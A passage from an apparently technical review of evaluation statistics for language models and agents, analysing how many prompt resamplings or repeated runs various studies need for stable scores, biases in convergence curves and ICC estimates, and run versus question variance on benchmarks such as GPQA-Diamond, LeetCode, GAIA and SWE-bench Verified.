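The variances in the same paper allow a test of this. For a score to be known to within 1 point, Llama-3.3-70B needs 39 resamplings on GPQA-Diamond, 8 on MMLU and 4 on SimpleQA. For the other four models, these numbers are enough in six of the twelve model-dataset pairs. With 39 resamplings, DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond is known only to within 2.2 points, and with 4, Claude's score on SimpleQA is known only to within 6.9 points.

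For an evaluator with one model and several datasets, the paper also offers the reverse shortcut of measuring the required number of runs on a reference dataset. For Claude, using GPQA-Diamond as the reference would give 16 runs, less than a tenth of the number needed for SimpleQA. The finding that convergence depends on both the model and the dataset weakens the case for both shortcuts, unless the evaluator has some evidence that the reference is at least as variable as the model or dataset it stands in for.

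### Why these curves always converge

The third step of the recipe has another weakness, common to many published convergence curves. Nobody can run every possible prompt, so the curve compares the average of $n$ resamplings with the average of the $M$ resamplings from which they came. The two averages have $n$ results in common. Their difference equals $1-n/M$ times the gap between the average of the chosen results and the average of the rest, so its variance is

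$$\left(1-\frac{n}{M}\right)^2V\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{M-n}\right)=\frac{V}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{M}\right).$$

The true error is the distance to the average over all prompts, and its variance is $V/n$. The curve therefore understates the typical error, showing it multiplied by $\sqrt{1-n/M}$. With 100 resamplings in total, this factor is 0.95 at $n=10$, 0.71 at $n=50$ and 0.32 at $n=90$. At $n=100$ the factor is zero, so the curve shows no error however noisy the model is.

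The overlap barely matters for a steady model and matters a great deal for an unsteady one. If $n^*$ is the count read off the curve and $R$ the number of fresh resamplings really required, then

$$\frac{1}{n^*}=\frac{1}{R}+\frac{1}{M}.$$

On GPQA-Diamond, a total of 100 resamplings gives $n^*=11$ for Grok instead of the correct 12, and $n^*=67$ for DeepSeek instead of the correct 196. The estimate $n^*$ can never exceed $M$. If it is above $M/2$, the required number is larger than the whole sample, and the reference average has not settled to within the tolerance either. An evaluator can correct the estimate with $R=n^*/(1-n^*/M)$, where $R$ is the required number.

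For Llama on GPQA-Diamond, the effects of the overlap and the strict percentile happen to cancel, so the recipe gives 28 resamplings, the same number the 90% definition requires with fresh prompts. For DeepSeek they don't cancel, and the recipe gives 67 while the definition requires 138.

The rerun curve in *When No Benchmark Exists* shows the same effect with a much smaller sample. In that study, one language model plays a user questioning the target model in eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, and another grades the transcripts. For the safe models, the gap to the ten-run average fell from 8.3 points after one run to 0.9 after nine.

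The overlap alone accounts for this fall, because removing one of the ten runs moves the average by exactly one ninth of the distance between that run and the ten-run average. Correcting the single-run figure for the overlap gives an estimated distance to the long-run score of $8.3/\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 8.7 points. Averaging nine runs divides that distance by three, to 2.9 points, and averaging ten reduces it to 2.8.

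The paper concludes that ten runs are enough for scores to stabilise within about 1 point. That may be true of the overall score. The curve describes single scenarios, but averaging over eight of them would reduce a typical error of 2.8 points to about 1 if the errors are unrelated. However, the paper also compares models within categories, which contain fewer scenarios to average over. For one scenario, the typical error in the difference between two models would be about 4 points after ten runs, uncomfortably close to the smallest differences of interest, which range from 5 to 20 points.

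Comparisons between curves remain valid despite the overlap, because the factor depends only on $n$ and $M$. The study also tested "abliterated" models, copies from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. With three runs, the gap for these models was already below 2 points, while the formula gives 4.2 points for the safe models. A safe model would therefore need over four times as many runs for the same precision. Abliterated models scored near the bottom of the scale, where scores have little room to vary.

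Other studies also report agreement with a full sample. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video, drew random subsets of its 50 prompts and called the ranking "perfectly stable" at 50, where each subset is the full set. Its own resampling with repeats gave margins of ±55 to ±69 points on the models' ratings, although two neighbours in the ranking were only 24 points apart. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) says that its agreement at 20 of 20 samples is perfect by construction. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) states that its curve shows rankings are stable within one set of generated cases, but that new cases could change them.

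A larger reference sample makes the overlap harmless, and it can also reveal bias in scores from fewer runs. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked models to list associations for abstract words and measured how well the kinds of association they gave correlated with those people gave. For Gemma-3-4B, the correlation was 0.322 over all 100 runs but averaged 0.309 over subsets of ten. Noise in a model's answers weakens the correlation, so fewer runs give a score that is too low on average as well as more variable. Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the shortfall is about the same for all models and so doesn't change their ranking. However, they measured it for only one model, and a model with noisier answers would have a larger shortfall.

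### Later work with reworded prompts

Models also differ in prompt sensitivity on measures other than accuracy. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) used eight prompt templates to ask models to predict how hard the questions on a Brazilian school-leaving exam are. The typical standard deviation across templates was below 0.65 for Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 1.60 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o would therefore need about six times as many templates as the other two for an equally precise average.

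An evaluator who runs each prompt once can't tell the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) separated the two using 12,000 answers to a request for new uses for plastic bottles. Variation between answers to the same prompt made up 11% to 34% of the total variance. This separation requires repeated runs of the same prompt, but if the aim is only an average over prompts, it is better to spread a fixed number of runs over as many different prompts as possible, because that reduces both kinds of noise.

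Some measures of prompt sensitivity don't converge to a stable value. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counted the distinct answers models gave as it added up to five paraphrases of each question. Such a count can only stay level or rise with more paraphrases, so a figure for five isn't comparable with one for ten.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) applied the rewording method of *ReliableEval* to open questions about language and literature. All 17 models answered the same rewordings, up to ten for each of 222 questions. People graded the answers to the original wordings, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers to the rewordings. The two sets of grades ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.988. Scores ranged from under 3% to over 70%, and with a spread that wide, a ranking can stay nearly the same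 when the wording and the judge change.

The same study shows how technical faults can look like sensitivity to wording. One model, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, produced no readable answer to 36% of the reworded prompts, and each failure counted as zero. It scored 19.3% with the failures included and 29.8% without them, where the second figure covers the 199 questions that had at least one readable answer. An evaluator who sees only the scores would find large swings between prompts and might add resamplings instead of fixing the set-up.

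### Whether the best prompt stays the best

Some evaluators want to find the best prompt instead of averaging over prompts. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested how stable that choice is. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 20 for MMLU, and tried them on three small open models. They repeated the comparison on five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions. Each model always output its most likely next word, so results varied between samples only because the questions differed.

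The rank correlation between two samples is 1 if they put the prompts in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. With 200 questions per sample, the averages were:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Which dataset needs more data depends on the model. Du and colleagues write that rankings are more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their figures support this only for Qwen. For Mistral and Phi, GSM8K is more stable at all three sample sizes. The dataset that needs more data also differs between DeepSeek and Claude in the ReliableEval experiment.

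If each prompt's score is its true accuracy plus an error that averages out over questions, then $\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, should grow in proportion to the number of questions. The results roughly fit this. For Phi on MMLU, the ratio is 0.9 with 50 questions, 2.2 with 100 and 4.6 with 200. Under this simple model, Mistral would need about 540 questions on GSM8K and 2,600 on MMLU to reach a correlation of 0.95, while Qwen would need about 1,900 on GSM8K and 600 on MMLU. These are rough projections from five samples each, and Qwen's correlations on GSM8K were especially uneven. The two benchmarks also had different sets of prompts, and prompts that differ more in quality are easier to rank.

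A high correlation still doesn't show which prompt is best. For Phi on GSM8K, where the order was most stable, two samples of 200 questions had the same top prompt only 20% of the time. For Mistral on MMLU, each of the five samples had a different top prompt. Du and colleagues explain that poor prompts are easy to recognise, but the best ones score so similarly that a new sample of questions changes their order.

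## Repeated runs on question-answering, mathematics and coding benchmarks

Studies that repeat runs with a fixed prompt agree that the run variance $w$ differs between models and between benchmarks, but they seem to disagree about how much evaluators gain by repeating runs.

### Different models on the same questions

In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues took the 100 newest public problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website, and asked 16 models from five providers to solve each one in Python. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3, and LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected the programs. They dropped one problem because some requests for it had failed, which left 15,840 judged answers.

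Here are six of the models under the longer prompt. The last column applies the required-runs formula at 95% confidence:

| Model | Score | $w$ | Variance ceiling | Runs for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.011 | 1.05 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 0.030 | 1.14 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 0.039 | 1.51 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.064 | 1.71 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 0.068 | 1.37 | 27 |
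| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.087 | 1.53 | 34 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's run variance is nearly eight times Qwen-Turbo's, and the 95% intervals for the two are far apart. With five runs of every model, an evaluator would know Qwen-Turbo's fixed-benchmark score to within a point, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's only to within 2.6 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher variance ceiling than DeepSeek-V3.2 but needs fewer runs, so a high ceiling, like a low ICC, doesn't always mean that a model needs many runs.

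Repeating runs on this benchmark does little to make the population score more precise. The median ceiling is 1.34, so even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for a typical model. For Gemini 3 Flash, they would narrow it by 23%. The ICC ranges from 0.59 to 0.95. Depending on the model, 65% to 95% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs, so most were either well within the model's ability or well beyond it.

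The ceilings barely changed with the shorter prompt, with a median shift of 0.05. Individual run variances changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.042 to 0.021, which would reduce its required runs from 17 to 9, although with 99 problems much of that drop could be chance. Some of the measured variance also comes from the judge, because the same program can pass or fail the time limit depending on how fast the judge runs it. About 7% of the programs exceeded the limit.

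*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in English and in Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Each model ran three times in each of the four conditions, and the researchers marked the answers by hand. The ICC ranged from 0.48 to 0.86. Grok-4 changed its answer between runs on about 10% of the problems, and the GPT-4o models did so on about 35%.

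Those percentages give a rough estimate of $w$. Three attempts at a question have mixed outcomes with probability

$$1-p_i^3-(1-p_i)^3=3p_i(1-p_i),$$

so the expected share of questions with mixed outcomes is $3w$. The run variance is then about 0.033 for Grok-4 and 0.117 for the GPT-4o models, and the required runs for ±1 point are about 13 and 43. If the percentages include changes from one wrong answer to another, these numbers are upper limits.

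Larger samples of runs come from Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*. They tested four sizes of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA-Diamond. Each model had at least 64 runs, at a temperature of 0.6. They calculated how many runs each score needs for ±1 point at 90% confidence:

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
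|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 questions) | 93 | 116 | 73 | 76 |
| AIME 2025 (30 questions) | 69 | 94 | 76 | 90 |
| GPQA-Diamond (198 questions) | 26 | 28 | 14 | 14 |

At 95% confidence, all these counts would be about 42% higher. Each count is an estimate with a standard error of 13% to 18%, so the difference between 73 and 76 is too small to be meaningful. The clearest difference between models is on GPQA-Diamond, where the two smaller models need about twice as many runs as the two larger ones.

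Accuracy doesn't explain that difference. The 1.5B model scores 40% and the 14B model 61.5%, which gives both a total variance $w+v$ of about 0.24. The run variance, calculated from the run counts, is about 0.19 for the 1.5B model and 0.10 for the 14B model. Guessing may explain part of this gap. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random has a pass probability of 0.25, which contributes 0.19 to the run variance, while a model that knows the answer contributes almost nothing. However, Zhu and colleagues always listed the correct answer first in these runs, so a model's preference for the first option would also affect the result.

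### The same model on different benchmarks

GPQA-Diamond has 6.6 times as many questions as one year of AIME. If a model had the same variance per question on both, it would need 6.6 times as many runs on AIME to get an equally stable score. In the results of Zhu and colleagues, the ratio is between 2.7 and 6.4 for every model. The models therefore vary at least as much per question on GPQA-Diamond, and AIME scores are unstable because the competition has only 30 questions.

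The data of Zhang and colleagues, with 50 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, allow the same comparison over more benchmarks. These are the run variances that follow from their published scores and standard errors for three of their four models (IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer):

| Benchmark | Questions | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
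|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| IFEval | 541 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,187 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| MuSR | 756 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Llama has the lowest run variance on every benchmark and Ministral the highest. For all three models, run variance is lowest on GSM8K and highest on MuSR. This pattern is more orderly than the one in the prompt-resampling results. But one model's results can't be scaled reliably to predict another's, because Ministral's run variance is 3.5 times Llama's on MMLU-Pro and only twice Llama's on MuSR.

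On IFEval, estimating a score to within 1 point at 95% confidence takes 4 runs for Llama, 5 for Qwen and 8 for Ministral. On MMLU-Pro, one run is enough for all three.

These counts may be too low for Llama 70B. Its best and worst runs on GSM8K differed by 4.8 points, but the expected gap over 50 runs would be about 1.7 points if answers varied independently. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 18.6 points, against an expected 3. Shifts that affect whole runs could explain these larger gaps, as could one or two failed runs. If the 4.8 points reflect ordinary variation from run to run, Llama 70B needs 5 runs on GSM8K instead of the one calculated from its run variance.

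### Letting the first runs set the number

Zhu and colleagues propose choosing the number of runs separately for each model and benchmark, with a rule for when to stop:

1. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a confidence level, then do a first batch of runs. They used 64.
2. Calculate the standard deviation $s$ of the total scores, and from it the required number of runs, $(zs/\varepsilon)^2$.
3. If that number is no larger than the number already done, stop. Otherwise, do the missing runs and return to step 2.

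On GPQA-Diamond, all four models could stop after the first batch. On AIME, all four needed more.

Because the rule uses total scores, it accounts for whole-run shifts, but it needs a large first batch. If a model needs 14 runs and the evaluator starts with 5, those five scores will by chance be close enough together to stop the test immediately about 16% of the time. The question-by-question estimate works with fewer runs, but it is also imprecise on a small benchmark. With two runs of their 99 problems, Zhou and colleagues' interval for a typical model's variance ceiling was 0.54 wide, and with five runs it was 0.33 wide. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 99 problems.

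Zhu and colleagues conclude that the right number of runs depends on the model and the benchmark. The run counts support this, but one of their arguments is weak. They checked whether the average of a separate set of 64 runs fell within 1 point of each estimated score. Three of the twelve averages did not, and two of those were for the 32B model. They take this as a sign that the required number depends on the model. But the 64-run averages are noisy too, and two or three of them would fall outside that range by chance alone.

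To test repeatability, they ran the 64-run evaluation again with identical settings for 20 models. On AIME 2024, the average was the same to one decimal place for 18 of them. Independent runs would almost never agree so closely. For the 1.5B model, two such averages should typically differ by about a point. The second set of runs probably reused the random numbers from the first, in which case the agreement doesn't show whether 64 runs are enough.

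### Rankings and differences between models

Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues tested how repeated runs affect a ranking of eight models. Their three runs in each of four conditions gave 12 single-run leaderboards. In ten of these, at least one pair of models was in a different order than in the combined result of the three runs. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a single swap between two nearly equal models was enough for a leaderboard to count as different. Going from one run to three did not change whether any model's difference from Grok-4, the top model, was statistically significant.

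They also report that two runs remove about 83% of the reversals, and they recommend two runs as a default. The 83% figure probably overstates the benefit, because the three-run ranking includes the runs they compare with it. The same overlap affects convergence curves. They also write that the standard error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{R}$, which would mean a 42% reduction from one run to three, but they report a 5% reduction. This discrepancy makes the 5% figure hard to interpret, so it is poor evidence that repetition hardly improves precision.

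Wang studied differences between models more systematically, using millions of marked answers. For every pair of models with similar scores, Wang took the difference between their marks on each question and split its variance into the two parts described earlier. Wang calls the run part, $w_A+w_B$, prediction noise and the question part, $\omega^2$, data noise. Their sum is the total noise.

The split can look completely different for a difference than for a single score. Wang's results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix real software, show this most clearly. They cover 150 models, apparently versions saved during training:

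| | One model's score | Difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with one run | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Standard error with endless runs | 1.8 points | 0.22 points |
| Variance ceiling | 1.5 | about 75 |

Repeated runs can reduce the standard error of the difference between two models' scores almost ninefold, but that of a single score by less than a fifth. This is because comparing the models on the same questions cancels nearly all the question variance here, leaving almost only run noise. With one run of each model, a gap has to reach 3.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. Ten runs of each would lower that to about 1.2 points.

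Wang gives an example with two training runs that start from the same model. With one answer per task, an unpaired comparison shows no meaningful difference between the two trained models. A paired comparison puts the difference at 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging the answers over five consecutive saved versions raises the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Based on the run and question variances that Wang reports, the expected difference is about 3.6, so the increase is close to what averaging out run noise should produce.

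Finished models have less in common than versions from the same training run, so more of the variance from the choice of questions remains in the difference between their scores. Wang compared finished models on MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question. The standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the runs. The ceiling is therefore at least 5, and about 20 runs of each model are needed to bring the standard error within 10% of its floor. For a typical single score in the LeetCode test, two runs are enough to get that close.

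Averaging over many runs can also establish differences that don't matter in practice. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a pass probability of 0.60 on every question and the other with 0.61. One run of each wouldn't reliably show which is better, since the difference in their scores would have a standard error of 7 points. With enough runs, an evaluator can be certain that the second model is better. But if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would get every question right.

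### Why repetition gains little in one study and much in another

Zhou and colleagues advise evaluators to do two or three runs and spend the rest of the budget on new problems. Wang finds that scores usually vary more from run to run than from the choice of questions, and recommends averaging many answers. They disagree mainly because the variance ceilings in the LeetCode test apply to single scores, while Wang's results apply to differences between scores.

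The LeetCode data provide a check on this. Zhou and colleagues compared neighbouring models by repeatedly resampling the same problems for both and counting how often the higher-scoring model stayed ahead. Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.3 points more than QwQ-Plus and stayed ahead 98.9% of the time. If the difference is normally distributed, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so one standard error is about 3.6 points. Subtracting the contribution of the run variances, which they also published, leaves a question variance of about 0.086 for the difference. The two models' run variances sum to 0.121, or 1.4 times as much.

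The same calculation is possible for the other two pairs of neighbours that they could separate:

| Pair | Run variance ÷ question variance, separate scores | Run variance ÷ question variance, paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and QwQ-Plus | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Turbo | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Pairing multiplies the ratio of run noise to question noise by about three to five. In two of the three pairs, run noise then exceeds question noise, as Wang found elsewhere. These figures are rough, and pairs that are easy to separate may have unusually low question variance.

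Even with pairing, the ceilings in the LeetCode test are only about 1.5 to 2.4, compared with at least 5 on MATH500. Temperature probably explains some of the difference, since Wang finds that run noise tends to dominate at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, and most of the LeetCode answers were sampled at 0.3. On CRUXEval, where models predict the inputs or outputs of short Python functions, run noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2.

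The benefit of repeated runs also depends on the problems. There is little variation to average out when four in five problems have the same outcome every time, and Zhou and colleagues say that repetition could help more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. They tested only one benchmark at one main temperature, so their data can't separate the effect of the problems from that of the temperature. They also leave open whether their conclusion holds at higher temperatures.

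The two recommendations suit different purposes. A developer who wants to know whether a change in training helped is comparing two very similar models, and more runs can reveal a gap that one run would miss. For a leaderboard of unrelated models, more runs may not help. Under paired comparison, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking, and the largest gap among those 12 was 5.5 points. If the question variance of these differences is similar to that of the three pairs above, a gap would have to reach about 5.8 points to be significant on 99 problems, even with unlimited runs, so only more problems could separate these models.

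That applies to the population score. On these 99 problems alone, the published run variances imply that five runs were enough to tell which model does better in about half of the 12 pairs.

### A predictable total with a variable split

Wang also found that each benchmark has a characteristic level of total noise. For two models with similar accuracy $\mu$ and one run each, the variance of the difference on a question is roughly $\mu(1-\mu)$, whichever models are compared. The standard error of the difference is then about the same as that of a single score. On a benchmark of 500 questions with both models near 50%, it is about 2.2 points, so a gap of less than 4.4 points is not significant. An earlier project, *Eval-Arena*, listed noise levels by benchmark, ranging from 0.4–0.5% on HellaSwag (10,042 questions) to 4.9–9.8% on HumanEval (164 questions).

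Wang explains the rule with the Beta distribution introduced earlier. If two models have the same pass probability on each question, and these probabilities follow that distribution, the difference between the models has no question variance. Each model has a run variance of $\mu(1-\mu)/2$, and the two add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$. Real pairs have some question variance, but the rule often still works. For the three LeetCode pairs, the actual standard error with one run of each model would be between 25% below and 8% above the predicted value.

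This rule predicts only the total noise. The number of runs needed depends on how much of that total is run variance, so it can still differ between models. On CRUXEval, the total noise was similar at both temperatures, but run noise dominated at one and question noise at the other.

Suppose two models each have a pass probability of 0.5 on every question in a set, so in any single run they get different marks on half the questions. The evaluator then lowers the temperature until each model always gives the same answer. If the two models' fixed answers are right or wrong independently of each other, the models still get different marks on half the questions. The total noise in a single run is unchanged, but repeating the run no longer reduces it. If the models settled on the same answers instead, the total noise would disappear, so its stability across temperatures is an observed pattern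 in language models, not a mathematical necessity. Wang notes that the pattern did not hold at low temperature when models reasoned step by step before answering.

The total variance of a single right-or-wrong score is exactly $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean accuracy, but the share that comes from differences between questions (the ICC) varies. The 1.5B and 14B models that Zhu and colleagues tested have the same total variance on GPQA-Diamond, but the 1.5B model needs nearly twice as many runs because its ICC is about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for the 14B model. The Beta distribution would give both models an ICC of 0.5. In the LeetCode test, all 16 models have ICCs above 0.5 under the longer prompt.

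The way Wang fitted the distribution may explain part of the mismatch. Wang combined the answers of models with similar accuracy and calculated one pass rate per question for the whole group. If one model always passes a question and another always fails it, the group's pass rate is 50%, although neither model's answers vary. Combining models therefore makes pass rates look closer to 50% than they are for individual models. The fitted distribution describes how hard the questions are for models of a certain accuracy, but it can't show how much an individual model's answers vary.

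Wang lists some exceptions to the general pattern. Llama models running on vLLM, a program for serving models, gave more repeatable answers than expected, probably because of faulty settings. Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model, tend to have pass probabilities further from 0 and 1 than other models with the same accuracy, so they would need more runs. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score close to chance have more total noise than the Beta distribution predicts, because their right answers are mostly lucky guesses that fall on different questions.

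## Repeated runs of AI agents

An agent works in many steps, issuing a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next, so a chance difference in one step changes the input to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues observed this in coding agents. In one task, the agent had to add a method to Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. The agent then wrote that it would search for the relevant class in one run and check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

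Repeated runs usually diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, two runs typically first differed at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0.

Factors outside the agent also add variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* lists slow or rate-limited services, rules for retrying failed calls, and graders that match answers loosely. In that study, a query that took more than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow server could turn a right answer into a failure.

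Even so, two runs can take completely different routes and both succeed. Early differences make a score less stable only when they change outcomes.

### GAIA and FRAMES

The study ran agents 64 times on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, which come in three levels of difficulty, and on 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES. It reports the question variance $v$ and the ICC, from which the run variance follows as $w = v(1-\mathrm{ICC})/\mathrm{ICC}$. Here are the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA, both with web search:

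| Level and model | Score | ICC | $w$ | Runs for ±5 points at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (53 questions), GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 3 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 | 2 |
| Level 2 (86 questions), GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 2 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 | 2 |
| Level 3 (26 questions), GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 3 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 | 6 |

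On Level 3, GPT-4o needs about 3 runs for a stable score and GPT-5 needs about 6. GPT-4o has less than half of GPT-5's run variance because it fails most of the questions nearly every time. GPT-4o still has by far the lower ICC, and the paper calls its single-run results essentially unreliable. That description is fairer in relative terms, since one run of GPT-4o has a standard error of 4 points on a score of under 7%.

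Even after 64 runs, the population score is very uncertain. The published 95% interval for GPT-5 on Level 3 is 28% to 60%, almost entirely because the level has only 26 questions. The same runs are enough to estimate its fixed-benchmark score to within about 1.5 points.

The paper presents retrieval questions like those in FRAMES as the more stable kind, mainly by comparing them with GAIA's Level 3. It also tested seven models on 50 questions from each benchmark, and those results point the other way:

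| Model | $w$ on FRAMES | $w$ on GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 0.089 | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o with search | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.070 | 0.059 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.076 | 0.058 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.080 | 0.053 |

All seven agents need more runs on FRAMES than on GAIA for the same number of questions. The difference is slight for GPT-4o and more than threefold for Qwen3, which scored only 13% on GAIA. An eighth agent, o4-mini deep research, showed the opposite pattern, with a run variance of about 0.095 on the full GAIA set and 0.066 on 100 FRAMES questions. This result is less certain than the others because the agent had only eight runs and a larger FRAMES sample.

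The paper also proposes that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, but its own FRAMES results are a counterexample. From GPT-4o with search to GPT-5, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 77.3% while the ICC fell from 0.735 to 0.496. With 64 runs of each model, run noise gives the 13.8-point difference a standard error of only 0.7 points, so GPT-5 is clearly better on these 50 questions. Whether it would also be better on other questions depends on how much the difference between the two models' scores varies from question to question, which neither model's ICC measures.

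### How many runs the ICC needs

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, the points at which its estimates of the ICC stopped falling. For GPT-4o on Level 3, for example, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64.

Much of the decline across the levels is a bias in the estimate. The paper uses the variance of the observed pass rates as the question variance without subtracting the run noise, $w/R$, so the estimated ICC comes out near

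$$\frac{v+w/R}{v+w/R+w}.$$

This falls towards the true value as $R$ grows, however steady the agent. The remedy is simple. The ratio $\mathrm{ICC}/(1-\mathrm{ICC})$ should equal $v/w$, and the bias adds $1/R$ to it, so an evaluator can subtract $1/R$ and convert back:

| Level and model | Published, 2 runs | Corrected, 2 runs | Corrected, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.558 |
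| Level 1, GPT-5 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 0.706 | 0.655 | 0.660 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 0.774 | 0.745 | 0.744 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 0.428 | 0.199 | 0.296 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 0.686 | 0.628 | 0.627 |

In five of the six cases, the corrected two-run figure is within 0.015 of the 64-run figure. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where the correction overshoots. GPT-4o answered fewer than two of the 26 Level 3 questions correctly in an average run, so its ICC there depends on a few correct answers. The advice to do many runs may be sound in such a case.

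Even then, the advice is for estimating the ICC, and an evaluator who wants the score may need a different number of runs. GPT-5's score is stable to within about 2 points after 32 runs on Level 3 or eight on Level 2. If 5 points is precise enough, six runs on Level 3 or two on Level 2 are enough.

### Ten runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that pass commands and results between a model and its tools) and ran each pair ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at zero. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation of the ten run totals, in percentage points:

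| Model | nano-agent, usual | nano-agent, zero | R2E-Gym, usual | R2E-Gym, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the standard deviation and seems to have raised it slightly, from about 1.2 to 1.5 points on average, though a difference of that size could be chance. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 to 15 points.

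To plan a comparison of two agents with the same standard deviation $s$, Bjarnason and colleagues use

$$R = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each, where $\delta$ is the true gap. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. At their median of 1.5 points, a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point gain takes 36. Both numbers concern these 500 tasks only, since the formula leaves out the question variance.

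Detecting a 2-point gain would take 2 runs at the lowest standard deviation in the table (0.7 points) and 13 at the highest (1.8 points). This difference is weaker evidence that the number of runs depends on the agent than it appears, because a standard deviation from ten runs is a rough estimate. Its 95% interval is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value, which is 0.5 to 1.3 points for the steadiest agent and 1.2 to 3.3 for the least steady.

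The two intervals barely overlap, but they belong to the largest and smallest of twelve estimates. If all twelve configurations had the same true standard deviation, the largest estimate would typically be a little over twice the smallest, and here it is 2.6 times. Bartlett's test, a standard check for unequal variances, gives a statistic of 12.5 here, and chance alone would give 11 on average. The largest estimate is also suspiciously close to the highest standard deviation possible with independent tasks. An agent that scores 22.3% on 500 such tasks can't have a standard deviation above 1.86 points, and it would reach that only if every task were equally hard for it. The ten totals don't establish that any of these agents needs more runs than another.

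### What the task-by-task results add

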